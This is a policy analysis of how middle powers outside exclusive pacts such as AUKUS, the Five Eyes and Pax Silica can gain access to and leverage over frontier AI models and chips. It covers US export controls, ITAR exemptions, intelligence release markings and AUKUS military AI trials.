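# Middle powers outside exclusive technology pacts and their leverage over AI

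## Middle powers, exclusive pacts and what the pacts control

In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a country with significant economic or technical weight that neither leads in AI nor controls access to the strongest models. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are common examples, while the United States and China lead. American firms and the US government also largely decide which other countries may buy the best chips, use the best models and see the defence information related to those models, often through small groups of chosen partners. A country outside one of these groups needs another route to access or something to bargain with.

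There is no agreed list of middle powers. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals from Astralis Foundation, has no fixed list but names the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, plus blocs like the European Union. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are not among the ten, though both fit the definition above, India for the size of its economy and the UAE for the money it can put into data centres. Politicians also use the term to appeal to these countries. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in Dublin in June 2026 that they should not compete for American favour, as Gillies (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says middle-power countries shouldn't compete for favor with the U.S*. None of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026)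 argues that together they can keep some choice over their technology.

A minilateral pact is an arrangement among a small, chosen group of states, such as AUKUS, the defence pact of Australia, the UK and the US. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly, and in mid-2026 the label covered Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, uses "frontier premium" for the gap between frontier models and open or cheap alternatives. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a country that loses access to the best model can switch to one. It gives up little if the premium is small, but has no good substitute if the premium is large. Leverage is the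 ability to change another party's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs.

The UK is a borderline case. It belongs to AUKUS, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, is based in London, and the British government set up the first AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. On access, Britain is much closer to the US than India or Switzerland is, but it has far less control than the US does. DeepMind's owner is American, and when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, the order covered "all foreign access", according to Winter-Levy et al. Britain counts as a middle power here because it cannot decide who gets frontier models, even though it is often among the first to get them.

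### What the gatekeepers ration

Advanced chips are the most visible of the rationed goods. Developers train and run large models on thousands of these chips, and very few firms can supply them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips inside American AI data centres. The US government rations advanced chips through export controls, legal rules that forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Chips that have already been delivered keep working after the rules change, so a refusal hurts later, when the buyer wants to expand or replace ageing hardware.

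Access to a frontier model is much easier to withdraw. The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers or a cloud partner's, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can therefore close an account, or a whole country's accounts, within hours, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. Customers are then left without a copy of the model. This is the main practical reason governments that were content to rent American models have become interested in open-weight ones.

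A government that shares defence or intelligence information cannot take it back, so states vet one another in advance. They sign agreements on handling classified material, clear individual people, and admit new partners slowly, if at all. The Five Eyes partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) grew out of signals-intelligence cooperation in the 1940s and has not added a full member since the 1950s. Money does very little to help a country get this kind of information, but it can help a good deal with getting chips if the exporting government allows the sale.

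### How concentrated compute and models are

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, based on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford puts the world total at 17.1 million, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The United States holds about 75% of that kind of capacity, China 15%, the European Union under 5% and everyone else about 5%, according to Epoch AI estimates for 2025–26 cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's market briefing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also uses Epoch's data, puts China's share at around 11% when measured by the electrical power the chips draw. The difference doesn't change the position of the middle powers. Those outside the EU share the remaining 5% or so with the rest of the world.

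Ownership by company is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These figures count chips by owner, regardless of location, so a data centre that one of these American companies owns in Norway or Japan adds to their share. A country can therefore host a great deal of compute and control little of it.

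South Korea ranks third in the number of leading AI models, but its developers trained them with far less computing power than American and Chinese developers used. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, which summarizes Stanford's index, lists 50 leading models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch's database, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. According to BestHub, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026, but stronger American models were released later that year, so this figure is a poor guide to the present gap.

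### Weaponised interdependence

Concentration matters politically because governments can use it as leverage. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account, starting with the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. The renewed US sanctions fell largely on foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. They had force because those firms needed the global financial network, in which the United States is central. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the US was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but his objection did not reduce European companies' dependence on the network.

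Farrell and Newman argue that large networks tend to grow unevenly, because newcomers gain most by linking to points that already have many links. A few points become hubs, and most traffic in money, goods or data passes through them. A state can use the network against others if it has legal authority over a hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. It can then learn what its rivals are doing by compelling the hub to hand over information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

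Two case studies show why the conditions matter. In financial messaging, which banks use to send one another payment instructions, the United States and its allies together have both the authority and the institutions to watch the network and cut others off, "so long as they agree". Europe's consent matters because SWIFT, the main messaging company, is Belgian. In internet communications, the United States alone has authority over the hub companies and can make them hand over information, but in 2019 it lacked the domestic institutions to order them to exclude other countries.

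Farrell and Newman's account explains much about AI. The leading developers are American, and export-control law lets the US government order them to cut off access, a legal tool that they found missing for the internet. The June 2026 cut-off was a clear example of the chokepoint effect. The watching effect is also possible, because a company that serves a model from its own machines can record what its customers ask, though domestic law determines how much of that a government may obtain.

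The hubs in chipmaking are spread over several countries. Washington has direct authority over Nvidia but lacks the same direct authority over the Taiwanese foundry or ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States therefore needs its allies to agree, much as it does in financial messaging, and this gives middle powers an opening. But holding a hub is only half of what the theory requires. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe has the lithography bottleneck but that its lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

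An older school of thought expects these advantages to fade. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman set out to answer, hold that dependence in a global economy runs in both directions, that several hubs can exist at once, and that gaps in the network fill in over time. The evidence on compute has so far contradicted them, as the five largest owners' share rose eight percentage points in under two years. The spread of capable open-weight models, many of them Chinese, supports their view better. Whether the advantages fade depends largely on the frontier premium, which nobody can reliably forecast.

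### When a threat gives leverage

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". An actor that holds a hub may still fail to win a bargain. If the target is sure a threat will be carried out, the threat works when the target would lose more from it (*L*) than from conceding (*C*). The threat is credible if the party making it can bear its own loss (*S*) from carrying it out. If the target doubts the threat and puts the chance of it being carried out at *p*, it compares *pL* with *C*, so even a threat of severe harm may fail if the target thinks it unlikely to be carried out.

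The frontier premium affects *L*, because a country that can switch to a nearly equal open-weight model loses little when the United States withdraws the best one. Time also affects *L*, since a target that can build a replacement within two years will accept two bad years to avoid a permanent concession. Middle powers are usually weak on *S*. A country that stops selling chip equipment gives up the revenue, and if the United States retaliates, it may also lose access to chips, cloud services and models.

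A small case from June 2026 shows the same comparison with an offer instead of a threat. The US State Department invited New Zealand to observe a Pax Silica summit, provided that it endorsed a joint statement on AI. In *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), officials at the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade advised ministers that the statement was "broadly consistent with New Zealand policy", so endorsing it meant conceding almost nothing. They also saw a chance to talk with US officials about access to frontier models, which Washington had just begun to limit, and recommended endorsing the statement. The United States got the endorsement by offering little, but the episode doesn't show that it could have obtained something New Zealand opposed.

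Middle powers' demands on Washington also vary in difficulty. The United States gives up little by letting an ally keep a model, but American laboratories would give up far more if they had to test their models differently or hold them back. A chokepoint that gives a country enough leverage to secure access may therefore give it far too little to change how a laboratory behaves. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend finding such chokepoints in almost every future they consider, chiefly to make the United States reluctant to cut a country off, which is the easier of the two aims.

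### Who belongs to what

The table gives the position of ten countries. AUKUS and the Five Eyes are long-standing groups with fixed membership. The chip rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and placed 18 partners in the top one, with few limits on the chips they could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, but it is still the clearest record of which countries Washington was ready to trust with chips.

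| Country | AUKUS | Five Eyes | Top tier, 2025 chip rule | Pax Silica, at 25 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed December 2025 |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed December 2025 |
| Canada | No | Yes | Yes | Guest |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | Yes | Invited as observer |
| Japan | No | No | Yes | Signed December 2025 |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | Signed December 2025 |
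| Netherlands | No | No | Yes | Signed June 2026 |
| India | No | No | No | Signed February 2026 |
| Switzerland | No | No | No | No |
| UAE | No | No | No | Member |

The Pax Silica dates come from governments and the press. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the first signatories. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that India signed on 20 February, and the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the Netherlands signed on 24 June. The New Zealand briefing lists the UAE as a member but does not list Canada or Switzerland as members or invited observers. Canada's guest status comes from the Elcano Royal Institute. The column goes out of date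 quickly. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank.

Only Britain and Australia are inside all four. Canada and New Zealand share some of the world's most sensitive intelligence with Washington, yet in June 2026 neither had signed the supply-chain declaration. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are outside the Five Eyes, but the United States courts them because they matter to the chip industry. The United States did not trust India and the UAE enough to put them in the top chip tier, but a year later both were in Pax Silica. A country's standing with Washington thus varies with the good in question and can change within a year.

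Switzerland is the only one of the ten countries that belongs to none of the pacts, although it is rich, friendly to the United States and strong in research. The chip rule alarmed some of its politicians, and a question about US limits on AI chip exports to the country was filed in parliament on 4 March (Swiss Parliament, 2025). Switzerland could still buy chips under the rule, which capped sales to second-tier countries while nearly closing the market to China.

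Countries also take part in the pacts to different degrees. By August 2026, ITIF counted 35 countries behind a separate, looser statement on AI opportunity, ten more than had signed the main Pax Silica declaration. In November a smaller group of ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Some of the closest ties are bilateral, so lists of signatories leave them out. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, singled out Washington's separate AI Acceleration Partnership with the UAE, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

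## AUKUS and the intelligence partnerships

AUKUS began in September 2021 as a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which officials now call Pillar I. Pillar II is joint work on advanced military technology, and The Diplomat (2025) lists its fields as undersea, quantum, AI, cyber, hypersonic and electronic warfare systems. The submarine work is limited to Australia, Britain and the United States. The three governments have discussed bringing other countries into Pillar II since 2024, but American arms-export law gives Australia and Britain terms that no other country has, and ministers cannot extend those terms to another country by inviting it to join.

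### The arms-export exemption

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern American exports of the military equipment, software, services and technical data on the US Munitions List, and exporters normally need a State Department licence. In a defence act for the 2024 fiscal year, Congress told the department to create an exemption for Australia and the UK if it could certify their export controls as adequate. Australia tightened its own export law in 2024 to qualify. The exemption, section 126.7 of the regulations, took effect on 1 September 2024, and the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) finalised it in December 2025.

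eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, the current text, sets five conditions:

- The transfer must take place to or within the physical territory of the three countries.
- Each party must be a US company registered with the State Department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User", meaning an Australian or British organisation that has passed vetting by its own government and Washington.
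- The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value must stay below the level at which Congress must be told, and the deal must not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
- The exporter must attach the usual notice on permitted destinations.

Classified items can qualify for the exemption, but it removes only the need for an arms-export licence. A company handling classified material must still meet its own country's security rules.

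Industry has used the system a good deal. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, who runs Pillar II in the department, said that about 620 Australian organisations had registered, that they had filed nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers to Britain and the United States, and that licence-free exports had passed A$460 million. These figures cover exports from Australia and give little indication of how much American technology has come in, which matters more for a country that joined the pact partly to get it.

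The Excluded Technology List is the main limit for countries already inside AUKUS. According to the US State Department, about 18% of the licence requests for Australia and Britain that it monitored over three months concerned items on the list. It processed them in 16.6 days on average, within the 30 or 45 days that Congress allows. For a British or Australian firm, the list therefore usually means a few weeks' delay and some paperwork. Canberra still wants looser rules, and Nockels's team has been lobbying congressional staff to ease the treatment of missile technology in the 2027 defence act. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised to shorten the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

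### Moving one sonar model between countries

Suppose an American company trains a model on US Navy recordings to detect submarines in sonar buoy audio. An Australian company wants to use the model and later share it with a partner in Japan or Canada.

The American company first has to work out whether the model is on the Munitions List. Category XI covers military electronics, including sonar. According to the eCFR text, it also covers hydrophones built for the listed sonar systems, and technical data about them. A model for finding submarines would very probably fall in this category, whether the State Department treated it as part of a sonar system or as technical data about one. If unsure, the company can ask the department for a ruling. A model for counting whales would more likely come under the Commerce Department's separate rules for civilian and dual-use goods.

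The company then checks whether the excluded list covers its sonar model. For many electronics, the list excludes only classified items. But CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, a copy of the list, excludes everything described in two of the sonar entries, XI(a)(1)(i) and (ii), along with directly related technical data, whether or not it is classified. The American company would therefore probably need a licence to send the model even to a vetted Australian user. Experimental electronic systems funded by the Pentagon fall under a different Munitions List entry, XI(a)(7), which the excluded list does not name. Such a system, for example one that recognises vehicles in drone video, might therefore be exported without a licence.

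The next transfer, to Japan, needs American permission whichever list the model is on. The State Department has said that an item sent to Britain under the exemption needs its authorisation before going on to a third country. The same rule applies to Australia. The Australian company would also need any permit that Australian law requires.

Retraining the model in Australia would probably not free it from American control. Authorized Users agree that equipment made from US technical data sent under the exemption stays subject to American re-export rules. If the US Navy's recordings count as technical data, as they probably would when a company uses them to develop a sonar system, an Australian model trained on them would carry the same restriction. An Australian company that wants to sell freely to Japan therefore has a reason to train on Australian recordings rather than American ones.

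Canada has had its own ITAR exemption, section 126.5, since long before AUKUS. It lets American companies send many unclassified items to registered Canadian users without a licence. Canada's exemption rests on a different part of the law from the AUKUS exemption and is narrower. The Federal Register of 2014 shows that it excludes all classified articles and missile technology, while the AUKUS exemption admits some classified items. The Canadian exemption also covers only trade between the United States and Canada, so the Australian company cannot use it to send the sonar model to Canada, although an American company might be able to send a similar unclassified one directly.

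| Transfer | If the model is not on the AUKUS excluded list | If the model is on it |
|---|---|---|
| US company to an Australian Authorized User | No licence | US licence, with fast processing |
| US company to an Australian company without that status | US licence | US licence |
| Australian user to a British Authorized User | No US licence | US approval |
| Australian user to a Japanese company | US approval | US approval |
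| Australian user to a Canadian company | US approval | US approval |
| US company directly to a Canadian registered user | No licence if the older Canadian exemption covers it | Depends on the Canadian exemption's own exclusions |

Companies asked for easier terms before the State Department finished the rule. One commenter proposed a general licence that would let the three countries pass unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes partners. Another wanted Canada's exemption folded into the new one. The department refused both, saying that Congress had defined the AUKUS exemption and had not included Canada, and that the fast-track procedure was meant for trade among the three countries. Canada gets fast processing of licences for direct exports from the United States, but not for re-exports from Australia.

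As a concession for deployed forces, the department now lets contractors move equipment outside the three territories without a new licence if they work with the armed forces of a member country and the item is not on the excluded list. An Australian contractor could take an eligible system to a base in Japan to support Australian crews, but could not hand it to a Japanese company there. A related rule allows some classified transfers to employees who are Australian or British dual nationals and have a security clearance of "secret" or above. An Australian-Canadian engineer in Adelaide may therefore be able to work on a system that a Canadian company in Ottawa cannot receive.

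Governments running a joint programme can sometimes transfer technology under legal authority other than ITAR, and the State Department says the exemption applies only where ITAR is the authority for a transfer. Much of the work in the trials below went through government laboratories. Private companies, which have most of the AI expertise, have fewer options.

### What the AI trials tested

The AI programme's first public trial took place at Upavon airfield in southern England in April 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) describes teams from the three countries jointly building machine-learning models to recognise military vehicles and running them on different drones, including the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian Insitu CT220. The vehicles taking part included Challenger 2 tanks, Warrior armoured vehicles and an OT-90, an infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. During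 the trial, the teams updated the models with new targets, shared the models and retrained them for different missions. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes retraining models in flight and swapping them between the countries' aircraft as world firsts.

Retraining in the field matters because a recognition model is unreliable on vehicles missing from its training data. If a force can train the model to recognise a new vehicle during a mission, it doesn't have to send its data home and wait for an update. Exchanging models is politically harder, because a country has to rely on another country's software to identify vehicles from its own aircraft, and because each model retains some information about its training data.

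The partners moved to ground robots late in 2023. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the TORVICE trial in South Australia tested whether autonomous vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network under attack. The UK government said the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. The trial was closer to wartime conditions than the one at Upavon, since a drone that performs well over an English airfield may do much worse when an enemy is jamming its signals.

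Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI enabled UAV trials* dates the next trial to February and March 2024, during Project Convergence, a large US Army exercise. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says that a human operator used the system to locate, disable and destroy ground targets. It reports faster target identification but gives no figures for speed, false alarms or missed targets. Outsiders can therefore tell that the three countries connected their systems, but not how well the models worked.

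The submarine-detection work is the closest to the sonar example above. In July 2025, at Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia, the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The algorithms processed data from the three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that an aircraft drops into the sea to listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but again gives no numbers. Pooling the data helps because each navy hears different submarines in different waters. The group stays small because recordings of a submarine show what a navy can hear, and an adversary who learned that could adapt.

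At the same exercise, the partners used AI-equipped air, land and sea systems to detect and delay a simulated amphibious landing in Queensland. Operators in Australia also controlled Excalibur, a very large British underwater drone, while it was in British waters. Late in 2025, another exercise in the series brought more than 200 people and about 30 new systems to Australia's east coast. In March 2026, the three armies shared mission and sensor data in near real time through a common command post on Salisbury Plain in England. In July, the partners tested seabed and undersea systems at the RIMPAC naval exercise in Hawaii.

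### What has reached the armed forces

Fewer results have reached regular use. In December 2023 the ministers said they planned to put the AI and autonomy technologies into national programmes during 2024. In August 2024 the British account of the Project Convergence trial still said the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". Since then, the three governments have not publicly named a Pillar II AI system that has entered regular service, and the P-8A algorithms flew as part of an exercise. The first deliveries they have promised are due to start in 2027, under a "signature project" that the ministers announced in May 2026 for interchangeable payloads and supporting systems for underwater drones.

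Nockels rejects the charge that Pillar II has delivered nothing and says much of the work is classified. He also defends the lack of a separate Pillar II budget. The money comes from Australia's ordinary defence investment programme, so each project should have a customer inside the armed forces who wants the result. Some of the publicly known contracts are small. Two Australian winners of an electronic warfare competition shared just over A$8 million, and three companies in a later undersea competition received a little over A$6 million.

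*AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*, from Australia's United States Studies Centre, argues that the pillar promised quick wins, unlike the submarines, and hasn't produced them. *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II*, from the same centre, credits the pillar with progress on export controls and on making the three countries' AI systems work together, but reports the common complaint that it is a "solution in search of a problem". In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Bryce Barros proposes that the partners start with a military problem they share, check whether existing equipment already solves it, and experiment only on what is left. He would judge the programme by performance and by the time from an agreed need to first use, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

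That measure seems right to me as a test of capability, though Pillar II has a second use that it would miss.

Three armed forces that have practised exchanging models, data and control of each other's drones can do it faster in a crisis, even if the particular models are obsolete by then. Edel (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AUKUS Turns Five*, an assessment for the US think tank CSIS, which credits the pact with building a framework for deterrence but says it must now show that the framework works. The signature project will also make mistakes more serious. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that AI-enabled underwater drones bring escalation risks that governments have not studied enough.

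### The 2025 review and the four candidates

The Pentagon opened a review of AUKUS in June 2025, which worried Canberra because the Trump administration had shown little attachment to pacts it inherited. The pact survived, and on 11 December the three defence ministers met in Washington and repeated the phrase "full steam ahead", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). The Pentagon did not publish the review at the time, so its detailed criticisms are hard for outsiders to judge. For Pillar II, the ministers emphasised "near-term warfighting objectives", which favours projects the three countries can finish soon and gives them little reason to spend time admitting new members.

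In September 2024 the AUKUS governments named Japan, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea as countries with which they were exploring cooperation on Pillar II. They have not publicly announced any of the four as a full partner, and the ministers' statement of May 2026 does not mention new partners.

Japan has gone furthest. The 2024 statement named its autonomous maritime systems as the first area for cooperation, and at Talisman Sabre in 2025 Japan worked with the three AUKUS members on sending instructions to an underwater drone by sound. The Diplomat calls it a "quasi-member". The United States Studies Centre sees growing trust in Tokyo's ability to protect secrets, but counts the sharing of information and intelligence among the problems that Japan, Australia and the United States still have to solve. Taking part in trials also doesn't give Japanese companies the exemption, so each American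 item they receive needs some other authorisation, while a British competitor may need none.

The case for Canada and New Zealand is different, since both already handle sensitive American intelligence. Neither appears as a participant in the Australian defence department's list of Pillar II exercises since 2024, and nor does South Korea, despite its advanced defence industry. The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* notes that South Korea could contribute long-range strike weapons and missile defence, and warns of diplomatic risks if the three members narrow the programme too quickly. But delay may suit the members, because each new partner brings another set of security rules, another export-control system and more companies competing for contracts, and the three have not yet finished aligning their own excluded lists.

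The candidates have some bargaining power because they could contribute, for example, Japanese undersea robotics or Korean manufacturing. To get the same legal terms as Australia, though, they would need to persuade Congress as well as the Pentagon. Australia, a full member with submarines on order, is still lobbying Congress over the excluded list, which suggests the process would be slow.

### Five Eyes, release markings and looser circles

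The Five Eyes countries share far more intelligence with one another than with anyone else, but members can't see everything the US collects. US agencies mark classified documents with the countries that may see them. "NOFORN" means that no foreign nationals may see the material, including those from allied countries. "REL TO USA, FVEY" means that the agencies may release it to the Five Eyes. Other markings name particular countries, such as Japan or South Korea. Paragraphs in the same report can carry different markings, so analysts in London may read a shorter version than analysts in Washington.

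The marking matters to AI because a model trained on secret material can reveal some of it. If the recordings used to train the sonar model were marked NOFORN, the American company would need a separate release decision before sending the model to Australia, even if the arms exemption allowed the export. Countries that receive intelligence are also expected not to pass it on without the supplier's consent, a restriction similar to the ITAR rule on re-exports. Canada may therefore know a good deal about what an AUKUS sonar system detects and still be unable to obtain the system.

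Governments can also limit what they share with their intelligence partners for political reasons. After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the mid-1980s, the United States gave it less intelligence, though New Zealand remained in the partnership. In 2025, American officials reportedly withheld material on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks from the other Five Eyes members.

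Documents that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked in 2013 mention two looser groups built around the Five Eyes. The "Nine Eyes" adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the "Fourteen Eyes" also includes Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. These groups share selected signals intelligence, much less than the core five do. Japan and South Korea rely more on bilateral agreements with the United States about protecting military information, and since December 2023 the three countries have also shared real-time warning data on North Korean missile launches. A country outside the Five Eyes can get a narrow range of intelligence this way if it has something useful to contribute, such as radar close to North Korea.

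The Five Eyes also cooperate through their interior and security ministers, who met in Sydney in August 2026. The UK Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) has a section on AI and national security, which describes how hostile states, terrorists and online fraudsters use AI and promises joint assessments of emerging threats. Canada and New Zealand are full participants in these meetings, unlike in Pillar II.

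### Published guidance on AI security

The Five Eyes cyber agencies have opened one part of their work to a much wider group of countries, whose own agencies co-sign the unclassified advice that the five publish on protecting AI systems.

The broadest example is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Germany, France, Israel, Chile and Nigeria. It advises developers on secure design, development, deployment and operation, with steps such as protecting model weights from theft and checking where training data comes from. In January 2024, Australia's cyber agency led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for organisations that use AI, with co-signers including Germany,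 Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden. It explains threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

Other documents had fewer signatories. Only Five Eyes agencies signed *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency led in April 2024. The lead agency seems to choose its co-signers case by case, and no outsider has a standing right to join.

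An outside agency that helps with a guidance document can comment on drafts, get to know its counterparts, and point its own industry to advice that other governments also give. But signing does not give it access to classified intelligence about attacks, and it cannot require AI companies to follow the advice, which is voluntary. The guidance is still the easiest way into these circles, and countries as different as Chile and Norway have used it. It may also help spread safety norms, since a developer that sells in many countries would rather meet one set of security expectations than eighteen.

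### Whether the circles affect civilian AI

For defence AI, AUKUS and the Five Eyes broadly form the inner ring of a single system in which trusted allies get the best technology. The law gives Australian and British companies an advantage, the sonobuoy algorithms came from three countries' shared data, and Japan has taken part only by invitation. Some accounts describe the partnerships as working this way for AI of every kind.

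The evidence that AUKUS improves access to civilian AI is much weaker. An ordinary chatbot is not on the US Munitions List, so the AUKUS exemption does not affect access to it, and an Australian company's status as an Authorized User does not entitle it to use a frontier model. However, vLex's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade*, a summary for exporters, notes that the Commerce Department also eased controls on other sensitive goods for Australia and Britain. Many of those goods have civilian as well as military uses, so AUKUS membership probably helped companies outside the arms trade.

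Countries did not need to belong to Five Eyes to get favorable access to American chips, since the top tier of the 2025 chip rule included fourteen countries besides America's Five Eyes partners. Membership did not guarantee access to AI models either, as the June 2026 cut-off also applied to Britain. The best evidence that membership helps is Five Eyes access to Mythos, but an arrangement for government agencies may not help a hospital or a bank.

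The partnerships may help their members more indirectly than directly. Officials who have exchanged secrets for decades know whom to call when Washington changes a rule, and a government that has already vetted its companies for defence work can more easily vouch for them to an American AI laboratory. These advantages are hard to measure, and New Zealand's officials, despite their intelligence ties, still looked to the Pax Silica summit for a chance to discuss frontier models.

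## Chip export controls: from country tiers to bilateral deals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which foreign buyers can get advanced AI chips. It never enforced the country tiers of January 2025. The Trump administration has instead negotiated with some countries one at a time, and in November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on five others. Most middle powers can now buy chips more easily than the tiers would have allowed, but Singapore, Malaysia and a few others have more reason to worry about their access.

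### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Few advanced AI chips pass through the United States before reaching foreign buyers. Nvidia designs them in California, a Taiwanese foundry makes them, and contractors in Asia or Mexico build them into servers, which can go straight to a data centre in Malaysia. American export law applies to that sale because the foreign direct product rule covers some foreign goods made with American technology.

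Under section 734.9 of the Export Administration Regulations, a foreign-made item must usually pass two tests to come under American control. The first requires the item to be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. Practically every leading AI chip passes this test because advanced chipmakers rely on American design software and machines. The second test concerns the item's destination.

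Passing both tests only means that American law applies (Federal Register, 2022). Whether the seller needs a licence depends mainly on the power of the chip, the destination country and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based. A Taiwanese factory can send a chip to a German company in Munich without a licence, but needs one to send the same chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary there. Some exporters thought the requirement for such subsidiaries had lapsed in 2025, so BIS confirmed it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

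The foreign direct product rule used to be narrower. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS aimed one version at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, extended the rule in 2022 to Chinese organisations working on advanced computing, and wrote another version for Russia and Belarus within a day of the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian version exempted goods from countries that adopted similar controls, which gave allies a way to avoid American licensing requirements on their own trade. Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment partly serve the same purpose.

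The version for AI chips at first covered only sales to listed groups of countries. The tier system extended it to the whole world, and BIS kept that worldwide reach when it formally repealed the tiers in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for exporters, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre in Warsaw can therefore buy Nvidia chips without a licence today, but the chips stay under American law, and the owner would need permission to resell them to a Malaysian company. Washington could also require licences for sales to Poland by adding it to a list.

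### The tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions by country. Its 18 favoured partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers there faced no cap. Buyers in about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect to be refused a licence.

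All other countries fell into a middle tier with limits on quantity. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, lists India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland there, alongside Yemen. Poland, the three Baltic states, Portugal and Greece were also in it, despite belonging to NATO. Harithas infers that being an ally was not enough for the top tier, and that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely resembled its own. Only ten of the EU's 27 members made the top tier, so a shipment of servers from Germany to a Polish customer would have crossed a tier boundary inside the European single market.

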